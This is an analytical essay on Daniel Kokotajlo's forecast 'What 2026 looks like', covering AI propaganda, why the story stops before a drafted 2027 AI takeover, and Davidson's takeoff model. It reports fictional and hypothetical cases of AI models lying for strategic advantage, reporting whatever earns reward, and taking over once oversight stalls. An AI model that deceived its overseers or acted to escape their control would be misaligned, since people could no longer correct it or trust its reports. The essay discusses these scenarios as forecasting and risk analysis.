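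Even small gains in how well propaganda spreads would matter, because they compound. Kokotajlo thought a tool that made a group's ideas spread 10% better would be "a big deal". If a message reaches 10% more people at each round of sharing, after ten rounds it has reached 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as many.

Kokotajlo expected ideologies to have unequal access to propaganda tools. If they all had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But larger ideologies have more money and data, so they build better tools and grow larger still, which leaves fewer and more powerful ideologies. A society divided among them becomes worse at noticing and solving its problems, including the dangers of AI.

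The conclusion depends on an unusual definition of when a takeover happens. In an earlier Center on Long-Term Risk post, *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. That could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his three examples, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. People have then already lost control of the future, even if the agent that finally takes over arrives much later.

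The claim that persuasion can improve before general intelligence was sound, but the claim about how better persuasion would affect society had much less support. Kokotajlo considered whether the truth would win more often if every side had excellent tools for making arguments. He thought this unlikely, mainly because two decades of the internet didn't seem to have had that effect. His view of the internet's effect was an impression, and the internet changed many other things at the same time.

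He labelled the post speculation and gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment. He expected defences to improve too, and public reasoning to get only somewhat worse, but in the vignette's 2026 it is a good deal worse than he expected.

### What propaganda does to the developers

In the story, propaganda makes the big developers politically powerful, since every small company that builds on their models passes on their slant. It also puts them under pressure from users, who expect a chatbot to hold the approved views of its territory. Companies keep their chatbots in line through the cycle of screenshots, outrage and retraining described earlier. Their own staff disagree about what the approved views should be. Some chief executives try to stop their AIs from saying things that might encourage higher taxes or tougher regulation, but many employees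 resist, and the executives only sometimes get their way. These pressures and disputes take up attention in companies where people still do the research.

A comment posted beneath the vignette in September 2021 estimated that the drag would slow the companies' research to about 0.9 times its normal speed. A year's work would then take a little over 13 months, and the companies would lose about half a year of progress over five years. AI would cancel out the drag if it made research about 1.11 times as fast.

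According to the same comment, there would be no notable safety regulation, which fits the story's deadlocked Western governments. Propaganda therefore slows the developers slightly but also keeps governments, the institutions most able to stop them, from acting. This loss of government oversight matters far more than a 10% delay, because the story's unpublished continuation had an AI takeover in 2027.

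### How the forecast fared

In his December 2022 review beneath *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda. He wasn't sure why, and suggested that he might just be in a more optimistic mood. He thought it was too early to tell whether events were departing from the forecast.

By 2026 Kokotajlo's verdict was harsher. "I basically missed this," he told Collier, although he thought there had been some AI propaganda, just less than he had feared. The nearest thing to the story's territories was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, and the move of some left-wing users to its rival Bluesky. But plenty of left-wing users stayed on X, and Collier pointed out that in the story AI had driven people apart. Kokotajlo agreed that the real split hadn't needed a push from technology.

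Kokotajlo suggested that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and used moderation to influence debate. That practice later became unfashionable, and some of the companies switched sides and supported Donald Trump. Training a chatbot to change minds is also technically difficult, because the company has to measure whether each user's mind has changed, which is hard to do quickly enough for reinforcement learning. Collier added that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, tend to give similar answers to controversial questions because they learn from similar texts. Kokotajlo found this plausible, but replied that a sensible company would bias its model only slightly, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

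He kept what he called "huge error bars" on the size of the effect. It might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising, or it might be negligible, and the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That uncertainty is reasonable for astroturfing and subtle nudges, which are meant to be invisible. It doesn't defend his prediction that the whole internet would divide into four territories, because everyone who used it would have noticed.

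The American midterm elections of November 2026 provided some evidence on the hidden part. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI detected that autumn. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of their work. The operation closely resembles the cheap deception that the vignette describes in 2024, but publication doesn't show that any reader believed the stories.

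Campaigns also used AI openly. *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026) cites one research group's estimate that Republicans and their allies spent $169 million on AI-generated advertisements. The party then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. The losses alone don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, since the party might have done worse without them.

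The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who won anyway. Kokotajlo had not described this route, since the chatbots in his vignette spread opinions their makers choose, while these tools passed on a foreign lie that their makers had no reason to want.

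### What experiments show about AI persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the vignette's central mechanism, a model that learns from measured changes in belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

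To test the mechanism, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, but that of the leading commercial models by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

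In the vignette, Kokotajlo's Christian Coalition falls years behind because it lacks big models, but one result from the experiment suggests that a group with a small model and enough data could catch up. The selection method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better. However, the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the factual claims made with it were wrong.

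AI also persuades better than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the same debaters, who had by then been specially coached. That advantage had come mainly from making more claims in each conversation.

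When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

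These results show that AI can persuade a willing listener, but to deadlock governments as in the vignette, it would have to sway whole populations. If one voter in ten had such a conversation several months before an election, a lasting shift of 1.9 points among them would move the electorate's average opinion by 0.19 points, and less if the other side used AI too. Even one in ten may be too high, since the participants were paid, their conversations in the 2026 experiments on attitudes typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people will argue about policy with a chatbot for that long unprompted.

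The small lasting effects could add up over repeated conversations. Each experiment measured the effect of one or a few conversations, whereas the vignette's chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people regularly, often as friends. Nobody yet knows whether the effects do add up, so Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as a question for future research.

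## Why the story ends in 2026

The vignette stops before 2027, and in the five years it covers, AI never makes AI research noticeably faster. These omissions are independent, since Kokotajlo could have written a 2027 in which people still did all the research, or a 2026 in which OpenAI's programmers finished their work in half the time. He has explained more than once why he stopped writing, but he has said much less about why AI doesn't speed up research, so any explanation of that has to come mainly from the story itself.

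### The reasons he gave, by date

Kokotajlo had planned the workshop around rounds of criticism and revision, so in August 2021 he asked for comments on the first five years before writing the rest. This is the only reason he gave at the time. It explains why he paused, but not why he chose to pause after 2026 or why he never resumed.

He explained this more fully in December 2022, after joining OpenAI, in his review beneath *What 2026 looks like*. He had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which an AI takeover happens. As he worked forward through the years, a takeover had come to look imminent. He found it "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to publish the rest of the story first, but he never got around to finishing the draft. Takeoff also begins in the draft, although he hadn't written much about it. He guessed that it would have led to the singularity in 2028 or 2029, with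 AI building Dyson swarms, which are fleets of solar collectors around the sun.

Two more accounts came with AI 2027 in April 2025. In his introduction to it, Kokotajlo wrote that he had intended to continue the vignette to AGI and beyond but "chickened out". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write AI 2027, wrote that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post and that Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. Alexander mentioned the missing sequel in the next sentence but didn't explicitly say that the job was the reason for it.

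The best-supported reason is that the subject was difficult. Kokotajlo gave this reason himself, and it already applied in August 2021, so it explains why the story stops just before a takeover. "Chickened out" may be a blunter way of saying the same thing. It may also mean that he lost his nerve, since most readers in 2021 would have found a takeover in 2027 absurd.

OpenAI's limits can't explain why the story originally stopped in 2026, because Kokotajlo didn't work there yet. He had at least several months, and perhaps more than a year, to finish the draft before the limits applied. The range is wide because accounts of when he joined conflict. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026, quotes him as saying that he joined early in 2022, but its own entry for December 2022 has him joining late that year. The limits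 may have kept the draft unpublished after he joined, but they did not prevent him from announcing in the review that his story led to a takeover in 2027. AI Futures Project also dates the first draft of what became AI 2027 to January 2024, some months before he left OpenAI, so he was evidently able to write while working there.

In the 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo compared the vignette with AI 2027. He wasn't discussing why he had stopped, but the comparison helps to explain why 2027 was so much harder. The vignette moves from text predictors to text generators, then to chain of thought, then to agents. He had found these steps by looking at the technology of 2021 and repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. AI 2027 adds very large bureaucracies of agents, online learning (models that go on learning while in use), completely new architectures and an intelligence explosion,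 in which AI improves AI faster and faster. A writer in 2021 could experiment with GPT-3 and imagine a better version, but had nothing comparable to work from when imagining an intelligence explosion.

Most of this testimony came after the fact. Kokotajlo has not published the draft, so outsiders can't check how long it is or what causes the takeover. He also wrote the review within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when a forecaster had good reason to want early credit for expecting fast progress. But he was publicly committing to a specific year, four years ahead, which could easily have embarrassed him. The original post had also promised to continue to an ending of that kind, though it gave no date, so he did not invent the ending afterwards.

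### A median of 2029 and a takeover in 2027

In the review, Kokotajlo said that when he wrote the story, his median timeline was "something like 2029", meaning he thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before then as after. AI Futures Project gives the same figure for August 2021, but it cites the review, so this is not independent confirmation. The best earlier evidence is from November 2020, when he gave a roughly 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. He thought that point could arrive before AGI, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but both indicate that he expected decisive events within about ten years.

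He had not held this view for long. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, from which AI Futures Project infers a median of about 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the chance to 40%, which suggests a median of about 2050. His median then became about twenty years earlier during 2020. By December 2022 it was 2027, and he wrote that most of this change came from public information rather than what he had seen at OpenAI. In January 2026 it was December 2030, closer to his view when he wrote the vignette than to the one he held at OpenAI.

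The takeover in the draft comes about two years before his median date for AGI, which is odd for a story that he first called his "median future". One possible reason is the difference between a median and a mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
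| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 13% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50% | |

If no later year has a chance above 10%, the mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Someone who writes a story by asking what is most likely to happen next will tend to follow the mode. They might leave out a war, a failed training method or a loss of investor interest because each is unlikely, even though at least one such setback will probably cause a delay. AI 2027 also follows the mode. According to Astral Codex Ten, it stayed centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028.

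The other possible reason is that the takeover in the draft didn't need AGI. Kokotajlo had argued in 2020 that AI that was weak at everything except persuasion could still bring about the point of no return, and propaganda has deadlocked several governments by the end of the vignette. He may have had both reasons in mind.

### Which abilities are missing?

Kokotajlo ended the review by challenging anyone surprised by a takeover in 2027 to reread the story and look for an ability that its AIs didn't yet have and that was crucial to AI takeover or to speeding up AI research. He counted an ability as present if it appeared in "some weak but rapidly-strengthening form". He hoped someone would find an obstacle he had neglected.

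The replies mostly concerned the Dyson swarms. One commenter put the chance of having them within eight years at 0.0001%. This led to a long argument about whether solar collectors could beam enough power at Mercury to take it apart without melting the machinery on its surface. Kokotajlo thought the melting objection was good, but it had nothing to do with AI research.

A fair test of his claim has to cover the daily work of a researcher at an AI developer, which includes writing code, carrying out long tasks, running experiments, having ideas and judging results.

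The AIs in the story's 2026 can presumably build websites, but it is less clear how well they would write research code. A professor's home page follows a familiar pattern, and anyone can see when it is broken, whereas a program that trains a language model can run for a week without an error message and still produce a bad model because of one wrong line. But AIs that can write code for ordinary jobs would still save a developer's engineers some time, so coding passes Kokotajlo's test.

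The story does show AI improving at long tasks. In 2024 the models go off track on them, in 2025 a trained system completes whole games of Diplomacy, and by 2026 assistants do paid work across the economy. This trend fits the description "weak but rapidly-strengthening".

The story gives no numbers for this trend, though, and the everyday requests in its 2026 entry are very short. Users ask whether to wear shorts, order toothpaste and an air purifier, or have a cover letter checked. Research involves much longer tasks. To finish a thousand-step task half the time, an agent that can't recover from mistakes must average less than one mistake per 1,400 steps. The story doesn't show how close Kokotajlo's assistants are to that rate.

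No AI in the story runs experiments on another AI, but publishers and campaigns have automated a very similar process for testing articles on readers. A developer could apply the same process to its own systems by having a model propose variations on a bureaucracy, score each one on a set of tasks and keep the best. In the story, human experts do this trial and error in 2025.

The developers also have good reason to automate the planning and supervision of training runs. At the story's 2025 prices, $1 billion pays for a hundred runs that would each have cost $1 billion in 2020, and someone has to plan and supervise them. The new chip shortage in 2026 would limit how many they could run. Even so, it would be hard to call this ability an obstacle, because the method already exists elsewhere in the story and only needs to be applied to a new use.

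The strongest evidence against Kokotajlo's claim is in the 2025 entry and concerns the ability to have good research ideas. He wrote there that AIs "just aren't smart enough to generate any particularly helpful new ideas". The ability is certainly weak, but to pass the test it must also be strengthening rapidly. The 2026 entry doesn't mention research ideas, so readers can't tell whether the ability is improving.

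However, the passage is about ideas for alignment, which are especially hard to check. Suppose that one AI idea in 500 is good. If the ideas are for making training cheaper and a $1,000 experiment can test each one, finding a good idea costs about $500,000, which a company that trains giant models can afford. If the ideas are for alignment and an expert needs two hours to assess each one, finding a good idea takes a thousand hours, about half a working year. The same weak ability could therefore be useful for making models more capable and nearly useless for making them safe. Kokotajlo didn't make this argument, but it is the best defence of his claim.

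The defence works only where tests that use little compute are reliable. A trick that improves a small model may fail on a large one, and the most valuable ideas often change what researchers choose to measure. People would still have to supply those ideas, so AI could not take over research in the story's 2026, though it could speed it up modestly.

The story says less about AI's ability to judge results than about its research ideas, but the evidence is nearly as discouraging. In 2025 the models give safety researchers unreliable answers, and the AIs that play Diplomacy often lie when asked whether they will betray someone. In 2026 chatbots learn to describe their own feelings in whatever way earns a reward, and no one can convince others that they know what the chatbots really believe. A company that asked such a model whether an experiment had worked might get the answer that the model's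 training had rewarded.

A developer could avoid the problem when a computer can score the result, for example by timing a program. But for many research questions, someone has to decide whether an improvement is real, whether it came from the change under test, and whether it is worth another month of computing. Nothing in the story suggests that AIs are getting better at these judgments.

Kokotajlo's claim therefore holds for coding and long tasks, and plausibly for experiments, but the story doesn't support it for research ideas or judgment. He may well have expected both to improve in 2027, but a reader couldn't tell that from the 2025 and 2026 entries.

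The published story supports his claim about takeover much better than his claim about takeoff. By 2026 the models persuade people, can lie for strategic advantage and talk regularly to hundreds of millions of users, and governments can't agree on how to restrain them. This matches his remark that he had written about the takeover in the draft, but not much about the takeoff.

### Why there is no speed-up before 2027

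One reason the developers' research doesn't accelerate in the story is that the AIs of 2025 have weak ideas and poor judgment. Another is that the trends behind the story included falling training costs but no separate contribution from AI labour, so nothing in them would have prompted Kokotajlo to ask how much work AI was doing at OpenAI.

A third reason is that the effect might have been too small to matter. A 1.1x research speed-up throughout 2026 would have let a developer finish the year's work about five weeks early. Kokotajlo wrote one entry for each year, and a gain of five weeks would not have moved any event to a different entry.

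A small speed-up still matters as a sign of what comes next. Kokotajlo mentioned a small effect of this kind in chip design, and he could easily have added a similar sentence about AI research to the 2026 entry to warn readers that a takeoff was near.

### Readers who expected decades

Kokotajlo wrote the review partly because he thought many people had misunderstood the story. Readers who expected advanced AI to be twenty or more years away had found the story's account of its five years about right. In his view, they hadn't noticed that a 2026 like the one in the story would be strong evidence that something drastic was about to happen.

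His complaint rests on a rule of probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a reader gives the vignette's 2026 a 70% chance of being broadly right, and would, after living through it, give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. The reader's estimate today must then be at least

0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

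Few people who expected AGI to take decades would have given that figure. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, is an example of someone with that view. According to AI Futures Project, in 2021 he gave transformative AI a bit more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about an even chance by 2060. He distrusted shorter forecasts because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety were biased towards them. Anyone who shared Lifland's estimates and also found the vignette about right had to give up one of those views or explain why such a 2026 wouldn't mean that AGI was close.

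A reader could reasonably have taken the remark about worthless ideas seriously and concluded that the AIs of 2026 were useful assistants with no prospect of replacing researchers. The commenter who dismissed the Dyson swarms expected AGI in the mid-2030s and a singularity in the 2050s or 2060s. When Kokotajlo asked about other disagreements, preferably about the years up to 2026, the commenter objected only that things escalated too fast afterwards. The two could therefore accept the same story up to 2026 and still disagree completely about what happened next.

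*What 2026 looks like* also gives readers many reasons to feel calm, and a reader could reasonably find it familiar and reassuring. In the story's 2023, the AI hype reminds people of self-driving cars and drone delivery, neither of which seems close, and by 2024 the hype has begun to fade. In the 2026 section, Kokotajlo compares AI with the internet, which hadn't accelerated world economic growth either, and writes that AI's effects on workers and companies are "not that different from what happened many times in history".

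The clues that pointed the other way were easy to miss. In the 2023 entry, almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030. The same entry mentions an unpopular theory that existing designs could handle the real world if they were a couple of orders of magnitude bigger, or could crash a hundred thousand times while learning to drive. Nobody in 2023 can afford either. But training costs in the story fall about a hundredfold every five years, so by 2028 the same money would buy about a hundred times as much training. A reader who did this calculation would have come close to Kokotajlo's own dates, but he didn't spell it out.

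### How far this was restraint

Kokotajlo had a draft for 2027 and believed the story was heading for a takeover, but he published only the years before it. "Restraint" describes this only partly. He held back something he had written, but he said he stopped because the subject was difficult and because he chickened out, not because he had decided on principle to avoid speculation. The limits that OpenAI later placed on him were also a kind of restraint, though imposed by an employer.

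The story doesn't show AI speeding up research inside AI developers, but there is no sign that Daniel Kokotajlo had worked out how AI would take over that research and then kept it to himself. His draft had little about takeoff, so if he had posted it in 2021, readers would have learned when he expected AI to seize control but probably not how the companies' own work had led there.

The vignette was less cautious than the word "restrained" suggests. Kokotajlo cut the story just before its boldest prediction, so its reputation for accuracy comes from the years that were easier to predict. When Collier asked how much that record should increase people's trust in his later forecasts, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". If he had published the draft, readers in December 2026 would have to weigh five fairly accurate years against a prediction of an AI takeover within the next thirteen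 months.

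## Research automation becomes explicit, 2022 to 2024

In January 2023, weeks after Kokotajlo disclosed that his draft of 2027 led to a takeover, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy quantified the step that the vignette had skipped. Davidson's model, developed at the foundation, which funds research on the risks of AI, was the version of Cotra's forecast in which AI helps improve algorithms and chips. Kokotajlo gave feedback on the research and wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023).

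### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He defined cognitive tasks as any work that people could do remotely, plus the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. He weighted each task by the amount people earned doing it in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task as readily automatable if automating it would be profitable, an organisation that made it a priority could adapt its work within a year, and there were enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. Both thresholds describe what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to use it.

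The model ranks every AI by one quantity, the effective compute that went into its training. For the largest training run in a given year,

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that needs half as much computation doubles effective compute, just as twice as many chips would. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, although he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for the size of this gap was thin. OpenAI had used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggests a factor of only about 100.

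With people doing all the research, he expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so crossing the gap would take

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

In the more detailed simulation that Open Philanthropy published, extra bottlenecks first lengthen this to 12 years. AI's own contribution to software, chip design and economic growth then cuts it to five. Davidson also ran the simulation 10,000 times with different assumptions and got a median of about three years, because many runs had a smaller gap or made AI research easier to automate than other work.

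The size of AI's contribution depends on how much faster work goes once AI can do a fraction x of the tasks. In Davidson's model, the immediate speed-up lies between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The lower figure matches the earlier coding example, in which AI that takes over a third of a project can speed it up at most 1.5 times. People move to the tasks that remain, and AI does only enough to keep up with them. The higher figure assumes an unlimited supply of AI workers, whose extra output partly makes up for the shortage of people elsewhere. For example, running ten times as many experiments can compensate for some poor judgment about which ones to run. Research goes two to eight times as fast if AI can do half the tasks, and four to 64 times as fast if it can do three quarters. Davidson based the power of three on economic evidence that he considered only weakly relevant, so the upper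 end is very uncertain. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which slows later progress.

The speed-up still grows substantially in the simulations. Five years before AI can do everything, the quality of algorithms typically doubles every 2.4 years. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks.

### Why AI research comes first

Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before most other work. There is plenty of code to learn from, and the job seldom involves handling physical objects. AI researchers also know their own work better than anyone else's, and they can use a new system without persuading customers or regulators. He estimated that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it would have automated 20% to 40% of tasks in AI research and sped it up by 1.3 to 1.8 times.

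This head start makes takeoff look shorter when measured across the whole economy, because AI research is already moving fast when the measurement starts. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was three years for the whole economy but five years for tasks in software and hardware research.

He thought that superintelligence would probably follow less than a year after AI that could do everything. Astral Codex Ten reproduces an example of the reasoning, in which 20,000 good researchers need two years (40,000 researcher-years) to double the efficiency of AI software. By the time such an AI exists, the work is 100 times harder, so the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the chips that trained the AI could run about 100 million copies of it. If the copies shared the work equally, they would finish in about two weeks, and the example allows a month. But they would all have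 to work at once, without waiting for each other or for experiments to finish.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) later studied this phase separately in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They start from the point where AI has automated AI research. Their model includes the diminishing returns from adding more researchers in parallel and how far software is from its ultimate limits.

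### Davidson's reasons for a slower course

Davidson gave takeoff about a 40% chance of lasting more than five years. Methods that automated a large share of work have often been no help with the rest. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing all of them. AI might likewise automate 20% of today's tasks through its speed and memory and then get stuck.

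More spending might also be slow to produce progress. New researchers can take years to reach the cutting edge, large teams duplicate each other's work, and chip production is hard to expand. Developers might run short of computing power for experiments, or slow down on purpose as they grew more worried about the risks. The model leaves out training data and the delay between building an AI and putting it to work, though Davidson expected that delay to be shorter in AI research than elsewhere.

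Davidson's median date of 2043 soon looked late. He also guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential around 2034, and within months Astral Codex Ten called that guess far too conservative. The dates depend heavily on the computation needed to train an AI that can do everything. When Davidson cut the median requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median date moved to late 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

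### The vignette's missing figures

When he wrote the vignette, Kokotajlo had assumed an even lower requirement of about 3 × 10^29 operations to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, roughly three million times fewer than Davidson's median of 10^36. In 2023 he entered his figure into the online version of the model, cut the gap between the two levels of AI from a factor of 10,000 to 100, and doubled the returns to software research.

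With these settings, AI does 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the singularity arrives in mid-2028. Kokotajlo found this close enough to what he had expected in 2021 that he tentatively made it "canon" for his story.

By Davidson's formula, AI that does 32% of the tasks makes research 1.5 to 3.2 times as fast. Even at the lower figure, a developer would finish a year's research in about eight months, which is too large an effect to leave out of a yearly entry. The figures therefore fit Kokotajlo's planned ending better than the published story, in which AI's research ideas are useless in 2025 and the 2026 entry contains no mention of research speeding up. The match also only weakly supports his dates, because he chose two of the three settings in 2023, after writing that he expected the singularity in 2028 or 2029.

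### Four, 13 and 40 years

Forecasters who knew Davidson's model well still disagreed by decades. *AI Timelines* (2023) records a three-hour written discussion that Oliver Habryka organized that November between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch. Each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

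Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed on most of the mechanism by which AI would speed up AI research. Cotra had come to think that forecasts should focus on when AI could replace a research engineer at an AI developer, because progress would be very fast from then on. Kokotajlo thought this was near, since GPT-4 was already good at coding. He was working on one of OpenAI's capabilities teams, and estimated that the team could work about ten times as fast with AI engineers that worked like remote colleagues but thought ten times as quickly.

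Habryka objected that much recent progress had come from using more chips, which extra engineers wouldn't supply. Kokotajlo answered that the factor of ten applied only to algorithms, and that algorithms accounted for about half of all progress. On that estimate, if the supply of chips grew no faster than before, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast.

Cotra thought the first AI engineers would provide much less than a tenfold speed-up, because companies would have to reorganise their work around them and language models were still much worse than people at learning something new from a few examples. Cotra had also expected in 2021 to see the kind of products that arrived only in 2023, and concluded that making an impressive system useful takes a lot of tedious work. Kokotajlo had been wrong about this too, but he thought developers could use AI engineers long before the wider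 economy did and that AI could do much of the tedious work itself.

Under Davidson's formula, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about 54% of research tasks if plentiful AI labour could make up for much of what AI couldn't do, and 90% if it couldn't. An AI that wrote and debugged all the code but had poor judgment might reach 54%. Reaching 90% would probably require it to choose experiments and interpret results as well.

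Erdil had broader doubts, and gave only an even chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. In his median scenario, individual AI developers earned perhaps $30 billion a year by 2033, but AI had not transformed the economy. AI helped engineers a great deal, but might lose track of long tasks, fail to fix complicated code and judge poorly which research to pursue. Kokotajlo expected these weaknesses to shrink rapidly. He also argued that an AI with poor research taste could still speed up research substantially just by doing the engineering.

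Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's forecast didn't allow enough for Hofstadter's law, which says that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to forecasts built by imagining a series of steps, not to trends such as the growth of solar power. He added that he could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, and had already doubled that to four years. His distinction was a reasonable defence of extending trends in computing power, but a weaker defence of his forecast for research automation, which he still had to imagine largely step by step.

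### A research handover with a date

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in six stages. The three forecasters estimated the probability they would give to AGI by 2027 as each stage came true.

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The world of November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
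| 2. Mid-2024 | Its developer trains it to be a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025 | Researchers at AI developers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

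In the fourth stage, researchers mostly supervise and debug the work of their AI assistants. According to rumour, one developer will keep its next model private so that competitors can't use it. In the fifth stage, a research handover, the company releases the model, but the public version refuses to help with machine-learning research. Leaks reveal that inside the company, the model is doing almost all of that research, while people watch the results improve, make suggestions and try to understand its experiments.

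The vignette stops at useful assistants, but in this scenario they come about 18 months before the handover. Kokotajlo later wrote that even in 2021 he had expected useful assistants to become widespread a year or two before superintelligence, because a company that had run a popular assistant for two years should be able to build a version that dramatically sped up its own research. He did not include this reasoning in the vignette, where readers could have learned from it why the story's 2026 was alarming.

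Erdil's estimate rose from 6% to 30% over the first four stages, then jumped to 95% at the fifth, when AI took over the research. Cotra questioned the jump because an AI might do research under human managers without being able to do everything else. Cotra thought an AI engineer would probably be excellent at coding, which its training covered, but slow to learn unrelated skills, much as a grizzly bear has an instinct for catching salmon. Erdil had taken the fifth stage to mean that AI could run the whole company. If AI could do only the research, Erdil's estimate would stay at 30% or rise slightly.

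The two sides therefore disagreed about the consequences of a research handover as well as its date. Kokotajlo thought it would make AGI by 2027 nearly certain, while Erdil thought it might be a narrow achievement, like mastering a difficult game.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later looked for a bet that could settle part of the argument. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't program. By his account, he thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of them within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't be able to within 15.

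### Later verdicts on the scenario

The six stages were a thought experiment, and Kokotajlo's real median for AGI was about a year later. Reviewers still checked the stages against events. One wrote in early 2025 that the predictions for 2024 had been "somewhat too aggressive", but not by a huge amount. The same reviewer thought Erdil's median world had been too slow, since OpenAI was on course for $30 billion in revenue in 2026, seven years earlier than in that world.

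Some participants revised their views at about the same time. Cotra had expected AI agents to take two to three years to master a new set of tests, but they were on track to do it in half that time, and Cotra's timeline became substantially shorter. Erdil cut his estimate of the time until remote jobs are automated from 40 years to 30, while Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027. There was less evidence that AI was already helping with research. One comment in the discussion put the usual productivity gain from AI at 5% to 30%, far below the doubling forecast in the scenario for later that year.

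In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months late, though he conceded that it might still be in the third. Another commenter suggested multiplying all the scenario's waiting times by 1.7, which would put the fourth stage in late 2026, the research handover in about September 2027, and superintelligence in mid-2028. But the later stages would not necessarily slip in the same proportion, because research in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of it.

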